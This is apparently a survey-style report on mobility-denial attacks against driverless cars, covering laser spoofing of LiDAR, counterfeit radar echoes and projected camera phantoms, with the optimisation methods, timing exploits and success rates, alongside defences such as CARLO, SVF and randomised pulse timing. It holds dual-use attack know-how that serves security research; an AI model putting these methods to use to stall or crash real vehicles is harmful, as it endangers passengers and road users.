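# Attacks that stall driverless cars with false obstacles and false red lights

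## How a driverless car decides to stop, and what these attacks aim at

A driverless car, or autonomous vehicle (AV), drives itself within a defined area with no human driver on board. It stops when its software registers an obstacle in its path or a red light ahead, so anyone who can make the software register either one falsely can hold the car in place on an open road. For example, a robotaxi might stay at a junction after the light turns green because its software has registered a car a few metres ahead, when the lane is actually empty.

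In *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2019) produced this result in simulation. They took sensor data that a real car had recorded at a junction, added the traces of a nonexistent vehicle, and ran the combined data through version 3.0 of Apollo, open-source driving software from the Chinese company Baidu. Apollo kept the car standing after the light had changed. The simulation showed only what the software would decide. Cao and colleagues did not test the attack on a real car, and they state that they had not shown it to work on a road.

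A false stop is a stop the car makes even though the road is open and the car has the right to go. A stall is a false stop that lasts until the attack ends or someone outside the car intervenes.

### From sensor to brake

Several pieces of software lie between a sensor and the brakes, and each works mainly from what the earlier ones pass on.

The car's raw data come from cameras, radar, satellite positioning and LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance by timing the reflections of its own laser pulses. One LiDAR scan produces a point cloud, the set of three-dimensional points where the pulses bounced off something. Spoofing means feeding a sensor a false signal that it processes as real. Cao and colleagues point out that the false signal is hard for the sensor to detect because it arrives through the same physical channel as the real one.

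Localization works out where the car is on a stored map. The software uses this position to keep the car in its lane and, together with the map, to compute the region of interest, the part of the camera image in which it searches for a traffic light. If the position is wrong, the software can search the wrong part of the image.

Perception turns the sensor data into a list of objects and traffic-light states. In Apollo 3.0, the software first used the map to discard LiDAR points that lay off the road. It sorted the remaining points within 60 metres into a 512-by-512 grid. A neural network then estimated the probability that each cell belonged to an obstacle. The software grouped cells with a probability above one half into clusters, and gave each cluster that passed a second confidence check a box with a length, width and height. A tracker compared the boxes from one scan to the next and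 added speed, acceleration and turning rate.

The perception system outputs a box for each object it detects, with the object's type, position, size and motion. A real car can return as many as a thousand laser points and a false one may be based on far fewer, but the later modules work from the boxes, not the points. They therefore treat a false car that gets through perception the same as a real one.

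Prediction takes the list of objects and estimates where each will go next. Planning follows, and *Too Afraid to Drive* (Wan, Shen and colleagues, 2022) divides it into the layers usual in industry-grade systems. A route layer picks the roads. A behavioural layer, which this report calls the "planner" from here on, decides whether to go, stop, turn or change lane. A local layer turns that decision into an exact path, and the control software carries it out with the steering, throttle and brakes.

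A static object in the lane is enough to make a planner stop the car if there is no room to go round it while keeping the safety buffer, the minimum clearance from an object. Apollo 3.0 could steer round a static obstacle, but by default only if the obstacle was at least 15 metres away. The false car at the junction was much closer, so the planner could only stop. A red light is also enough to make a planner stop. A cautiously designed planner also stops for a light that the software cannot find or read, since driving on would mean guessing that the light is green.

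A planner that stops in these cases is working normally. Wan and colleagues suppose that companies deliberately make their planners lean towards stopping, because a single fatal crash can lead to lawsuits, a ruined reputation and a suspended business. Outsiders can hardly check this hypothesis, because the companies keep their code private.

The chain of modules is somewhat dated. In *SoK*, a survey of 53 papers on attacks and defences for driving software, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022) found that the modular design dominated in industry and that single networks running from camera to steering appeared only in demonstrations. Developers have since moved more of the chain into large learned models. But attack research from the survey's period targeted particular modules, with more than 86% of the surveyed work aimed at perception, and it is hard to understand without knowing the chain.

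### What counts as mobility denial

A mobility denial attack aims to keep the car from making its trip rather than to make it crash. Shen and colleagues call it mobility degradation. They start from mobility-as-a-service, in which people buy transport by the trip, as with robotaxis, instead of owning a car. The attacker manipulates the output of an AI component so that the car stays stopped on the road for a long time. The false output is either a static obstacle blocking the way, from object detection, or a light that stays red, from traffic-light detection. The passenger arrives late, and the stopped car may also block the traffic behind it. Of the 48 papers in the survey that presented new attacks, Shen and colleagues cite four for this goal, three on obstacles and one on traffic lights.

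Attacks meant to cause a crash often keep the vehicle ahead off the list of detected objects, so that the planner does not brake for it. Others falsify the lane lines or the car's computed position until the car drifts out of its lane. Attacks on traffic rules hide a stop sign or make a red light register as green. Mobility denial instead adds a restriction that does not exist on the road.

However, the same technique can serve different kinds of attack. Shen and colleagues cite the same traffic-light attack twice, once for a red light that registers as green and once for a light that stays red. When Cao and colleagues put their false car in front of a moving vehicle, Apollo planned a stop from 43 km/h within one second, which on a real street could injure passengers or cause a rear-end collision. A stall can also endanger people outside the robotaxi because, as Wan and colleagues note, a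 blocked lane pushes other drivers into the oncoming one.

Shen and colleagues classify these attacks as violations of integrity, which means that nobody has tampered with the data, rather than availability, which means that a service is there when its users need it. A robotaxi that will not move may look like a loss of availability, but they classify attacks by their effect on a single AI component, whose "users" are the modules further down the chain. A perception module that reports a false car has delivered its output on time, but the output is wrong because an attacker changed it. They reserve availability for attacks that make a component late or silent, for instance by cutting its message channels or crashing it, and they found no such attack in any of the 53 papers.

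Wan and colleagues describe semantic denial of service, in which the software runs normally but makes an overcautious driving decision, so that the car fails its mission or performs it much worse. That decision is the only symptom, whereas an ordinary software bug would show up as a crash, a hang or corrupted memory. Their category is broader than mobility denial because it includes a car that gives up a turn or lane change it needs. It also differs in placing the fault in the planner, which in their attacks overreacts to real objects that perception has correctly reported, such as cardboard boxes at the roadside.

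They cite a video of a Waymo robotaxi that got stuck for more than ten minutes at traffic cones that did not block its road. The display inside the car showed the surroundings correctly, so they suspected the planner, but they had no official account of the cause.

The two papers share several authors, and their labels do not conflict, because a single stall can be both an integrity failure in perception and a denial of service to the passenger. Shen and colleagues also count it as a loss of availability when an attack makes the car fall back on human operators. Driverless fleets do have remote assistance staff, who answer a car's queries or suggest a path when its software is uncertain, so a stall that begins as an integrity failure could end up close to a loss of availability.

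### Who might want to stall a robotaxi

The driverless fleets that these attacks could target have grown a good deal since those papers. Waymo's recalls of November 2026 covered 4,488 vehicles, apparently its whole US fleet, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Its service had reached 14 cities by September, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). In California, it completed 1,528,823 driverless rides that month, about 357,000 a week, according to state regulator's data reported in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). Baidu's robotaxi service, Apollo Go, had a presence in 30 cities by October and covered about 34 million autonomous kilometres in the third quarter, according to *百度Q3财报* (杨, 2026).

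Hubbard also reports that Waymo's remote team helped cars at 161,824 stops in California that quarter, about four for every 100 rides. Cars routinely stop and need help, so a single false stop might not stand out.

The motives for causing a stall are mostly conjecture. Wan and colleagues suggest that a rival company might stall a competitor's cars to damage its reputation. They also mention political and financial motives, by analogy with denial-of-service attacks on the Internet, but don't go into detail. Protest would be a political motive and extortion a financial one, although extortion needs an attacker who can repeat the stall at will, which is much harder than causing it once. Wan and colleagues also suggest that someone might block the road in front of a police or fire station. They don't name any attacker who has tried any of this.

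Driverless cars have already caused the kind of harm in the fire-station scenario without an attacker. Maxwell (2026), in *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones*, summarised a CNN investigation which found that Waymo's robotaxis had disrupted emergency response. Underscore SF's *Recent Waymo Prank, Slew of Human-Like Errors Show Cracks in Self-Driving Future* describes a prank involving about fifty of Waymo's Jaguars in San Francisco. The prank suggests that people will interfere with the fleet for fun, but not whether any of them would go to the trouble of forging an obstacle or a red light.

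Driverless cars also make needless stops by accident. Wan and colleagues argue that these stops are a security problem as well as a safety one, because an attacker can cause them more often and choose where they happen, such as on a highway ramp.

### What the attacker knows and what a test covers

A white-box attack uses knowledge of the target software's inner workings. Shen and colleagues use the term strictly, to mean complete knowledge, including the design of the AI component and the parameters of the sensors. A gray-box attack uses some of this information, and a black-box attack uses none. About two thirds of the attacks in the survey were white-box, 24.1% were gray-box and 9.3% were black-box.

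Cao and colleagues made the white-box assumption, arguing that an attacker could reverse-engineer the software. Apollo doesn't require reverse-engineering because Baidu publishes its code. Commercial fleets generally don't publish theirs, so a white-box success against Apollo is weak evidence about a Waymo car. Some black-box attacks try to address this limitation. Researchers craft the false input against their own model, then test whether it also fools one they cannot inspect. Wan and colleagues needed the planner's code to find its flaws, since they were building a tool for developers, but exploiting a flaw required only an ordinary object in the right place.

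How much of the car the researchers tested also matters. A component-level test covers one part of the software alone, for instance by checking whether the detector reports a car that is not there. A system-level test covers how the whole car drives, with all the modules running and the car's movements changing what its sensors pick up next. A detection error may not affect the driving, because the tracker may smooth it over or the object may be too far away to matter. Only about a quarter of the surveyed works included any system-level test. Mobility denial also requires the car to stay stopped, and the definition by Shen and colleagues sets no minimum time for "prolonged".

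The green-light simulation falls somewhere between the two levels. The false car passed through perception and reached the planner, but the recorded data could not change in response to what the driverless car did. This matters less for a stationary car than for a braking one, because a stationary car's view hardly depends on its decisions. The replay left out the difficulty of keeping a beam on a real sensor for minutes at a time, and the remote assistant, who might look at the camera image and see an empty lane.

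## False obstacles made with lasers aimed at LiDAR

The false car that kept Apollo stopped at the green light consisted of at most a few dozen points added to each LiDAR scan. The way LiDAR measures distance lets an attacker create such points with light alone, without touching the car or breaking into its software.

### How a counterfeit pulse becomes a point

A LiDAR's laser pulse travels out and back, so the sensor calculates distance by multiplying half the echo's delay by the speed of light. One nanosecond of delay corresponds to about 15 centimetres. A basic sensor cannot distinguish its own echo from another laser's pulse. If a stronger pulse arrives while the receiver is open, the sensor calculates a distance from that pulse's arrival time and records a point there, even if no object is there. The direction still comes from the sensor's own scan, so an attacker can move a false point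 nearer or farther along a beam but cannot move it off the beam.

Cao and colleagues built on two earlier demonstrations. In 2015, Petit and colleagues recorded a LiDAR's pulses and replayed them from another position. The replayed pulses arrived late, so the false points could only appear farther away than the attacking device. Shin and colleagues removed this limit in 2017 by exploiting the scan's regular timing. They attacked Velodyne's VLP-16, which fires its 16 lasers in a fixed order at fixed intervals. An attacker who detects one pulse can predict when the next ones will leave and time a false pulse to make a point appear closer than the attacking device. The attacker also needs this regular timing to give a false object a chosen shape.

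Shin and colleagues could place about ten points in a single horizontal line. With better equipment, Cao and colleagues raised this to about 100 points, spread over all 16 vertical angles and 8 degrees horizontally. About 60 of them, near the centre of the beam, appeared reliably.

However, a hundred false points are not enough on their own to make the software detect an obstacle. Cao and colleagues added their points to Baidu's recordings of streets in Sunnyvale, California, and ran Apollo's perception software on the result. They replayed the patterns from Shin's experiments and from their own, moved their own patterns to 100 different angles around the car, and tried 100 random patterns of 160 points each, four to six metres away. Apollo did not report a false object in any of these tests, probably because a real car at that distance fills a much wider angle with many more points.

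### Making sixty points register as a car

Cao and colleagues then looked for an arrangement of the 60 reliable points that would make Apollo's neural network respond as it does to a car. They treated this as an optimisation problem and first defined what an attacker can change.

They started from a pattern that their laser had really produced and moved it as a whole. They could turn it around the sensor by an angle θ, shift it towards or away from the sensor by a distance τ, and stretch its height by a factor s. A point at (x, y, z) then moves to

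x′ = x cos θ − y sin θ + τ
y′ = x sin θ + y cos θ
z′ = s z

The search therefore has three unknowns instead of three coordinates for each of 60 points. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that this covers only part of what the hardware can do, so a wider search might have succeeded more often.

The network receives eight features for each cell of Apollo's grid, such as the number of points and their mean and maximum height, rather than the points themselves. When false points land in a cell, its new count is the sum of the real and false counts, its new mean is a weighted mean of the two, and its new maximum is the larger of the two. Cao and colleagues wrote these rules as a differentiable function so an optimiser could calculate how moving the pattern slightly would change the network's output.

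The optimiser also needed a measure of how close it was to a false car. Two of the network's outputs decide whether Apollo reports an object: objectness, the obstacle probability of each cell, and positiveness, the confidence score whose average over a cluster has to exceed 0.1. Cao and colleagues combined the two into a loss, a number for the optimiser to make as small as possible:

loss = sum over all cells of (1 − positiveness × objectness) × weight

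The weight is highest where the attacker wants the false car and decreases with distance from that spot, so the loss is small when both scores are high there.

A standard optimiser often got stuck because the loss was bumpy on a small scale and nearly flat on a large one. Small steps ended in the nearest dip (a local minimum), and large steps followed the bumps in the wrong direction. Cao and colleagues solved this with global sampling. They spread starting points evenly over the range of turns and shifts that put the pattern in the target area, ran the optimiser from each, and kept the best result.

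They tested the method on 300 scans, sampled evenly from a 30-second recording. An attempt succeeded if Apollo reported an obstacle two to eight metres in front of the car. With 60 points and global sampling, about 75% of attempts succeeded. The average success rate across the attack strengths they tested (20, 40 and 60 points) rose from 18.9% with the standard optimiser to 43.3% with sampling. The paper reports this improvement as 2.65-fold, although the two averages give 2.3-fold, and its introduction gives the standard optimiser's success rate as 30% rather than 18.9%.

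Apollo labelled all the false obstacles as vehicles, although the loss did not specify a type. One false obstacle made with 20 points contained 283 points in Apollo's output. The additional points were ordinary reflections from the ground. Apollo flattens the point cloud into a grid, which loses information about height, so it grouped the ground points with the false ones.

Cao and colleagues fitted each pattern to a single scan, but an obstacle must persist to stall a car. They therefore applied the successful patterns unchanged to the next 15 scans, about a second and a half of driving. Patterns with 60 points still succeeded more than 75% of the time on average. The attacks also usually worked despite imprecise hardware. When they recorded the laser's output five more times and applied the same transformation, 90% of the 60-point attacks succeeded.

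### The freezing attack

Cao and colleagues used these patterns in the junction simulation to carry out what they call the "AV freezing attack". The false vehicle appears while the car is waiting at the red light. It is well within the 15 metres required for the planner to pass a static obstacle, so the car stays where it is when the light turns green. Because the waiting car is stationary, the attacker can keep the laser on it. They write that the car could be permanently frozen and block the junction, but they did not measure how long a real attack could last.

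The simulation favoured the attack because Cao and colleagues built it from scans in which the false vehicle had already got past Apollo's perception system. It therefore shows what Apollo does when the attack works in scan after scan. At a success rate of 75%, some scans would show an empty lane, which might let the car move again, depending on how the tracker handles those gaps.

The simulator, Apollo's Sim-control, also has no physics and moves the car exactly as planned. For a car that stays still, how the false points were made is a bigger concern. The researchers produced them indoors on a 16-laser VLP-16, then added them by computer to a recording from a 64-laser sensor on a real car. They reasonably argue that the two sensors work on the same principle, but they did not carry out the attack on the larger one. The attack also relied on white-box access.

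Apollo 3.0, the version in the simulation, is now a historical case. Later work tested newer versions of Apollo's perception, with mixed results.

### Why so few points are enough

A car a few metres ahead normally returns about 2,000 LiDAR points across some 15 degrees. In *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2020) investigated why 60 points could be enough to fake one. The optimised patterns explained little because they did not transfer between detectors. Of 20 patterns that fooled Apollo 5.0, none fooled PointPillars or PointRCNN, which have different designs.

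Real cars sometimes return very few points, either because another vehicle hides most of the car or because the car is far away. Sun and colleagues suspected that the detectors had learned to accept sparse cars without checking whether they were hidden or distant. To test this, they took 100 partly hidden cars from KITTI, a public collection of driving recordings, cut out their points and moved them to an open spot five to eight metres in front of the sensor, where a real car would have been fully visible. All three detectors still reported every car, and for 99.5% of the cars their confidence changed by less than 10%. Results were similar for 100 cars that had originally been more than 30 metres away.

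Sun and colleagues attribute this to how the networks process space. A detector must infer a whole car from its visible part, but it responds mainly to the local arrangement of points. The object hiding the rest of the car is elsewhere in the point cloud, so the network does not connect it with the visible part. The detectors are also designed to recognise a car wherever it is, which makes them insensitive to whether the density of its points fits its distance.

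Sun and colleagues used this to build a black-box attack that requires only the points of a partly hidden or distant car, taken from a recording or generated from a 3D model. By then their laser could produce up to 200 stable points. In tests on about 15,000 KITTI scans, the attack succeeded more than 80% of the time on all three detectors when it used more than 60 points, and the success rate levelled off at around 85% above 80 points. Sun and colleagues summarise these results as a mean success rate of about 80%.

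Nearly all of these tests were digital. The researchers produced only two carefully controlled patterns, of 140 and 47 points, with a real laser and inserted them into the recordings. These succeeded in 88% of scans on Apollo 5.0, 98% on PointPillars and 75% on PointRCNN.

Unoptimised spoofing patterns also worked much better on Apollo 5.0 than on PointPillars and PointRCNN, although they had produced no false obstacles in the earlier version of Apollo that Cao and colleagues tested. Sun and colleagues suspect that Apollo's overhead grid discards too much information.

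The attack succeeded more often as PointPillars and PointRCNN became more accurate during training. Sun and colleagues then retrained both detectors on scans that contained false cars. The attack's success rate fell only from 83.6% to 70.1% on PointPillars and from 88.3% to 79.7% on PointRCNN, while accuracy on the real cars that were hardest to detect dropped by more than 10%.

### CARLO and SVF

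The two defences that Sun and colleagues propose use the fact that a solid car blocks light.

CARLO is a check that runs after the detector. It divides the box around each reported vehicle into small cells and calculates the share of cells that laser beams passed through to reach something farther away. The share is low for a real car because its bodywork stops the beams, but high for a sparse false car because most beams pass through the place where the car is supposed to be. In the researchers' data, the shares for real and false cars did not overlap.

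This calculation took about 100 milliseconds per vehicle, nearly as long as the detection itself. CARLO therefore first runs a faster test that compares the number of points behind the box with the total number in that direction. Reflections from the ground make the fast test less reliable, so CARLO uses it only for the clear cases and runs the full calculation on the rest. This reduced the average time to about 8.5 milliseconds.

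CARLO reduced the attack's mean success rate to 5.5%. At least 99.5% of the vehicles it rejected were false, and the few real vehicles it rejected were all at least 40 metres away. CARLO also removed some of the detectors' own mistakes, such as a flower bed reported as a vehicle. Such a mistake could cause a needless stop, so the check has some value even without an attack.

Sequential view fusion (SVF) builds the same idea into the detector. It starts with the front view, which is the scene as it appears from the sensor. In this view, a partly hidden car lies right beside the object that hides it, while the points of a false car are scattered among background points. One network estimates the probability that each point in the front view belongs to a vehicle. A second network then uses the points and these probabilities to detect objects in three dimensions.

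The order of the steps affects how well the defense works. Sun and colleagues also tested two existing designs that combine the front view with an overhead or 3D view. The attack worked as well on them as on PointPillars alone, because the front view had little influence on the result. SVF reduced the attack's mean success rate to about 2.3%, but developers have to retrain the detector and accept a small loss of accuracy. For example, the average precision of PointPillars on cars that were moderately difficult to detect fell from 76.9% to 74.1%.

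Sun and colleagues tried to defeat both of their own defences. Against CARLO, they optimised the false points to produce a smaller box, which would contain less empty space, but the box hardly changed size. Against SVF, they tried to raise the scores of the false points, but the average score stayed below 0.2, compared with about 0.73 for real vehicles. They acknowledge that others may find stronger attacks.

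They were more worried about better lasers. They wrote that if an attacker could inject around 1,500 points, the detector would arguably have no way to distinguish the false car from a real one, and braking would be the safer response. That advice is sensible for avoiding a collision, but it also means that a convincing enough false car would achieve mobility denial by making the vehicle stop.

### Newer sensors: random timing and pulse fingerprints

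Lasers soon passed that threshold. In *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023) injected more than 6,000 points into the VLP-16, across more than 80 degrees, and could draw recognisable cars, people and letters. Each point was off by about 10 centimetres, and the whole pattern jumped by about 35 centimetres between scans. An attacker with this equipment doesn't need to exploit a weakness in the detector, because they can draw a complete car.

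Sato and colleagues conclude that the assumption behind CARLO and SVF no longer holds, although they tested neither defence. For CARLO, this follows from its design. If false points cover the whole surface of the imaginary car, no beam appears to pass through it, so it looks solid.

But nearly all the earlier studies had used the VLP-16, and of the seven LiDARs on which Sato and colleagues measured point injection, it was the only one that let them choose the shape the false points formed. Another older Velodyne model, the VLP-32c, fires two lasers at a time, so false points come in pairs at the same distance. The newer sensors have features that interfere with the attack more directly.

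Timing randomization varies the interval between pulses, so the attacker cannot predict when the LiDAR will fire next. A fake pulse still produces a point, but at a partly random distance. The typical error ranged from 1.5 metres on the RoboSense Helios to 110 metres on the Leddar Pixell. Even an error of 1.5 metres is enough to scatter the points of a fake car along the line of sight.

Pulse fingerprinting marks the sensor's own light with a code. The Hesai XT32 sends two pulses for each measurement, and the spacing between them is probably the code. Hesai does not document this, so Sato and colleagues inferred it from measurements. Random pulses occasionally matched the spacing, which let 113 false points through.

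According to *A Survey on Security Attacks and Defense Techniques* (2020), Shin and colleagues had already proposed both random pulse directions and random waveforms in 2017. But manufacturers added these features mainly to stop neighbouring LiDARs from interfering with each other, so nobody had designed them to withstand an attacker.

Sato and colleagues estimated the effect on object detection by applying the measured errors to a simulated car at 15 distances up to 14 metres and running five detectors trained on KITTI. The point counts below are measurements, but the success rates come from this simulation.

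| LiDAR | Relevant feature | False points injected | Modelled success across five detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Velodyne VLP-16 | none | 6,523 | 80–100% |
| Velodyne VLP-32c | two lasers at once | 9,711 | not modelled |
| RoboSense Helios | random timing | 3,203 | 2–54% |
| Livox Horizon | random timing | 19,182 | 17–39% |
| Intel L515 | random timing | 321 | 0–24% |
| Ouster OS1-32 | random timing | 28 | 21–47% |
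| Hesai XT32 | pulse fingerprint | 113 | about 3% lower on average than with no fingerprint |

The modelled rates for the sensors with random timing leave out the limits on the number of false points. This makes the OS1-32 look weaker than it was in the laboratory, where only 28 false points registered. Its laser uses an unusual wavelength that the researchers' equipment could not match, but this protects the sensor only as long as suitable lasers are hard to buy.

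Random timing was clearly the better protection against false objects. Fingerprinting blocked most of the points, but the hundred or so that remained were usually enough because, as Sun and colleagues had found, detectors readily report a car from sparse points. The attacks' success fell substantially only when the model let through as few as ten points, and even then not for every detector.

The success of random timing also depends on the detector's training data. Sato and colleagues compared five versions of PointPillars, each trained on different recordings. Averaged over the random-timing sensors, including the Pixell, the attack succeeded 10% of the time on the version used in Apollo 6.0 and 16% on one trained on Waymo's public data. It succeeded 90% of the time on a version trained on Lyft's data and 100% on one trained on nuScenes, another public dataset. Those two versions would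 report a car from as few as ten points, so almost any clutter in the right place was enough.

These results update the earlier ones for Apollo. It detected the false car in 88% of cases with no randomization, 48% with the timing errors of the Helios, and no more than 1% with those of the other four sensors. The combination of sensor and detector therefore matters more than either one alone.

Sato and colleagues recommend making the timing as random as possible, but their own results suggest that this advice is too simple. On the KITTI version of PointPillars, the attack succeeded 2% of the time with the small errors of the Helios and 60% of the time with the very large errors of the Pixell. They counted any detected object that overlapped the intended position as a success, even if it looked little like the planned car. This standard is lenient, but it is suitable for judging stalling attacks,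 since a planner may stop for any object that blocks the lane.

An attacker who cannot make false points form the shape of a car might still flood the sensor with random ones. On the Livox Horizon, this made the shape of the whole room disappear from the scan. A driverless car might well stop if its LiDAR returned only noise, but that would be closer to jamming than to a false obstacle. *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026) notes that software can typically detect jamming from the sudden change in the density of points.

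These results do not establish how Waymo's cars would respond. Sato and colleagues could not test Waymo's LiDARs because the company does not sell them on the open market, and a detector trained on Waymo's public data is not the software its robotaxis use.

### Attacks on a moving car

Cao and colleagues had named aiming as the main difficulty in a real attack, since the beam has to stay on a small sensor on top of a car. *Navigating Threats* (2024) describes a partial solution called PLA-LiDAR, which injected thousands of points while the attacker's vehicle and the target moved at similar speeds. Matching speeds avoids most of the aiming problem because the two vehicles hardly move relative to each other.

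*On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, February 2025) describes a device that automatically finds and follows a LiDAR. The researchers used it from the side of a private test road against a car approaching at up to 60 km/h. In earlier attacks on moving targets, the targets had moved at about 5 km/h at most.

In one test, researchers projected a false wall at a fixed place on the road. The car's LiDAR recorded an average of 1,016 false points when the car was 20 to 30 metres from the wall, compared with 248 at 50 to 60 metres and 410 within the last 10 metres. The wall was densest at about the distance where a car at 60 km/h has to start braking.

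The target in that test was the VLP-32c, an older sensor with a predictable scan. Sato and colleagues chose it as a worst case because some driverless cars may still use old LiDARs, and they state that random timing directly defeats this kind of injection. The false wall does show that an attacker doesn't need full control over the shape, though a flat wall is easier to fake because pairs of points at equal distance fit it well. The paper also presents an attack that overcomes pulse fingerprints, but it hides real objects rather than adding false ones.

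Sato and colleagues then attacked a vehicle while Autoware.ai, an open-source driving system, was driving it, which they say nobody had done before. They report that both creating false objects and hiding real ones could have serious safety consequences. They focused on collisions and hard braking, so the experiment provides little evidence of how long a false object could hold a car in place. But a car waiting at a light is a much easier target than one approaching at 60 km/h. If a robotaxi still relied on a LiDAR with a predictable scan, the difficulty of aiming would no longer be a strong reason to dismiss the freezing attack.

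Researchers still disagree about how practical these attacks are. *ATLAS* (2026), a benchmark for testing detectors, simulates a roadside attacker who can inject thousands of points per scan, and calls this attack practical because it requires only publicly available scan patterns. *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* argues that spoofing is hard to sustain against moving vehicles because it requires precise aiming, tight timing and continuous contact, and turns instead to malware inside the sensor. The two positions are compatible for a stationary car with an old LiDAR, where aiming is easier and the scan pattern is known. Random timing weakens the argument in *ATLAS*, because the attacker can no longer use a published pattern to predict when each pulse will leave.

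In *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026), Nagata, Koide and colleagues use false points to corrupt the car's estimate of its own position, and propose a defence that compares the estimate with readings from motion sensors. *Cross-Modal Phantom* (2026) coordinates false signals to the camera and the LiDAR so that the two sensors' errors agree. An abstract reposted in Security Boulevard's *ndss 2025 phantomlidar cross modality signal injection attacks against lidar* (2025) describes using electromagnetic interference instead of a laser to add points, in tests on five commercial LiDARs.

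Much of the research has focused on hiding real objects. *Explainability-Aware Frustum Attack* (2026) gives the usual reason: a hidden object is more likely than a false one to cause a fatal collision. This priority makes sense for road safety, but it has left the freezing attack with less follow-up research than one would expect given its age.

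## False obstacles made with radio signals, images and shaped objects

Random pulse timing makes it hard to put a false car into a modern LiDAR's point cloud. But driverless cars have other sensors, and LiDAR perception can also mistake a real, trivial object for a vehicle. Researchers have created false obstacles with counterfeit radar echoes, pictures shown to a camera and specially shaped objects.

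The effect of a false obstacle depends on how the driving software combines data from its sensors. According to *Navigating Threats*, companies such as Waymo, Pony.ai and Baidu mostly merge camera and LiDAR data, either by fixed rules or with a neural network, and assume that at least one sensor is reliable under most conditions. This works well when one sensor misses a real object, but less well when one reports a false object and another reports an empty lane, because the software has to decide which is right. If it errs towards caution, an attacker can stop the car by deceiving one sensor.

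### Counterfeit radar echoes

A car's radar sends out chirps, radio signals whose frequency rises steadily for some tens of microseconds. By the time an echo returns, the radar is already transmitting at a higher frequency, and the gap between the two frequencies grows with the length of the round trip. The radar measures this gap, called the beat frequency. For an object that is not moving relative to the car, it then calculates

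distance = (beat frequency × speed of light × chirp duration) / (2 × bandwidth)

where the bandwidth is the range of frequencies the chirp covers. An object 13 metres ahead returns its echo after about 87 nanoseconds, so a copy of the chirp that arrives with the same delay registers as an object at 13 metres. The radar works out speed from small changes in the echo between one chirp and the next, and an attacker can imitate those too.

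Direction is harder to fake than distance. The radar works out where a signal came from by comparing it across several receiving antennas. An attacker with one transmitter can choose how far away a false object appears, but the object always appears in the direction of the transmitter.

Sun, Balakrishnan and colleagues (*Who is in Control?*, 2020), a different team from the one that built CARLO, overcame this with two transmitters. If the two signals are closely related, the radar's direction-finding algorithm cannot separate them and reports one object somewhere in between. In one test, transmitters at −10 and +7 degrees produced a single object at 4 degrees, whereas the team's formula, the mean of the two directions, would put it at −1.5 degrees. The difference may come from unequal signal strengths, which they found could move the object sideways.

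Their equipment needed one to three microseconds to recognise a chirp, far too long to fake a nearby object by replying to that same chirp. They therefore sent the copy later, when the radar was repeating its waveform. Like the laser attacks on the VLP-16, this method exploits a predictable schedule. It also lets the attacker place a false object nearer to the car than the transmitter is.

The attack worked reliably only up to 26 metres from the car and within the radar's narrow field of view, about 10 degrees to either side. The attacker also has to know the type of radar and its waveform, but not the perception software. Shen and colleagues call this gray-box knowledge.

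### What the radar experiments showed about stalling

Sun and colleagues tested five scenarios in an open parking lot with a Lincoln MKZ running Baidu's Apollo. In the only stalling attack among them, the car stood 20 metres from the transmitter, as if stopped at a red light, and a false obstacle appeared 13 metres ahead in frame after frame. Apollo decided not to move when the light turned green.

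As in the laser simulation, distance mattered. Apollo drove round a false obstacle more than 15 metres away if the road had a second lane. Sun and colleagues suggest blocking both lanes with several false obstacles. They had created four at once, but all in the same direction because they came from one transmitter. They do not describe a test with both lanes blocked.

Sun and colleagues describe their test as a software-in-the-loop experiment. They deceived a real radar on a real car, passed its detections to Apollo and recorded Apollo's driving decisions. This is more limited than the description by Shen and colleagues, who list the work among the few tests in which driving software had full control of a real vehicle. The radar worked at 60 GHz, whereas most car radars use about 77 GHz, and it sat on the roof because of the cabling.

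The car also carried a LiDAR and cameras, but Apollo's information about the false obstacle came from the radar. The experiment is good evidence that a radio signal can keep a false object in a real radar's output, and that Apollo will wait behind such an object. It is much weaker evidence that the attack would work on a robotaxi whose LiDAR shows an empty lane at the same time. Sun and colleagues also did not measure how long they could keep the car stopped.

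The other four scenarios concern dangerous driving. In one, a false obstacle 27 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h caused emergency braking. In another, Apollo changed lane to avoid a false obstacle. The last two also shifted the apparent position of a real vehicle out of the car's path, so that the car would have hit it. This requires at least two transmitters, one of which drowns out the real echo, while a stall requires only one transmitter.

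In one of the crash scenarios, the attackers slowed the car with a false vehicle and then switched the signal off, and the car accelerated again. A radar stall would therefore probably end soon after the signal stops, unless the car had already sent a request for help.

Sun and colleagues propose two defences. In the first, the radar randomly varies the starting phase or frequency of its chirps, much as newer LiDARs vary their timing, so a copy of the expected chirp no longer matches. With random phases, the false obstacle smeared out instead of forming a clear peak. With random frequencies, the false obstacle had no meaningful effect.

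The second defence looks for statistical differences between normal signals and signals under attack, and was 98.9% accurate. But all 3,000 test signals came from attacks, so this figure doesn't measure false alarms, where the defence rejects a real echo. A defence that often did this would be of little use in a moving car.

### Projected and displayed phantoms

A camera doesn't measure distance directly, so a flat picture of an object can look much like the object itself to a detector. In *Phantom of the ADAS*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020) call such a picture a phantom when a driving system treats it as real. They tested two driver-assistance systems, Tesla's Autopilot in a Model X and the Mobileye 630, which gave false warnings. Both systems support a human driver, so these were not tests of driverless cars. The Tesla tests date from 2020 or earlier.

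In one test, researchers projected a pedestrian onto a closed road as a Tesla approached at 29 km/h. The car slowed only to about 23 km/h. In another, they put a television screen in the road to stand in for a digital billboard and played an advertisement in which a stop sign appeared in one corner for a fraction of a second. The Tesla stopped in the middle of the road.

To find out how long a phantom has to be visible, the researchers projected stop signs onto a white screen two metres in front of the car for one to 24 video frames (41 milliseconds to one second). The Tesla detected every sign that lasted longer than 416 milliseconds. Vumetric's *Split-Second Phantom Images Fool Autopilots* (2020) gives the same figure, rounded to 0.42 seconds, and an eighth of a second for the Mobileye.

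Nassi and colleagues say on their project page that the stop sign in the billboard test appeared for 125 milliseconds, but in a later article they give 500 milliseconds. The longer time fits the Tesla measurements better, while the shorter one exactly matches the figure for the Mobileye.

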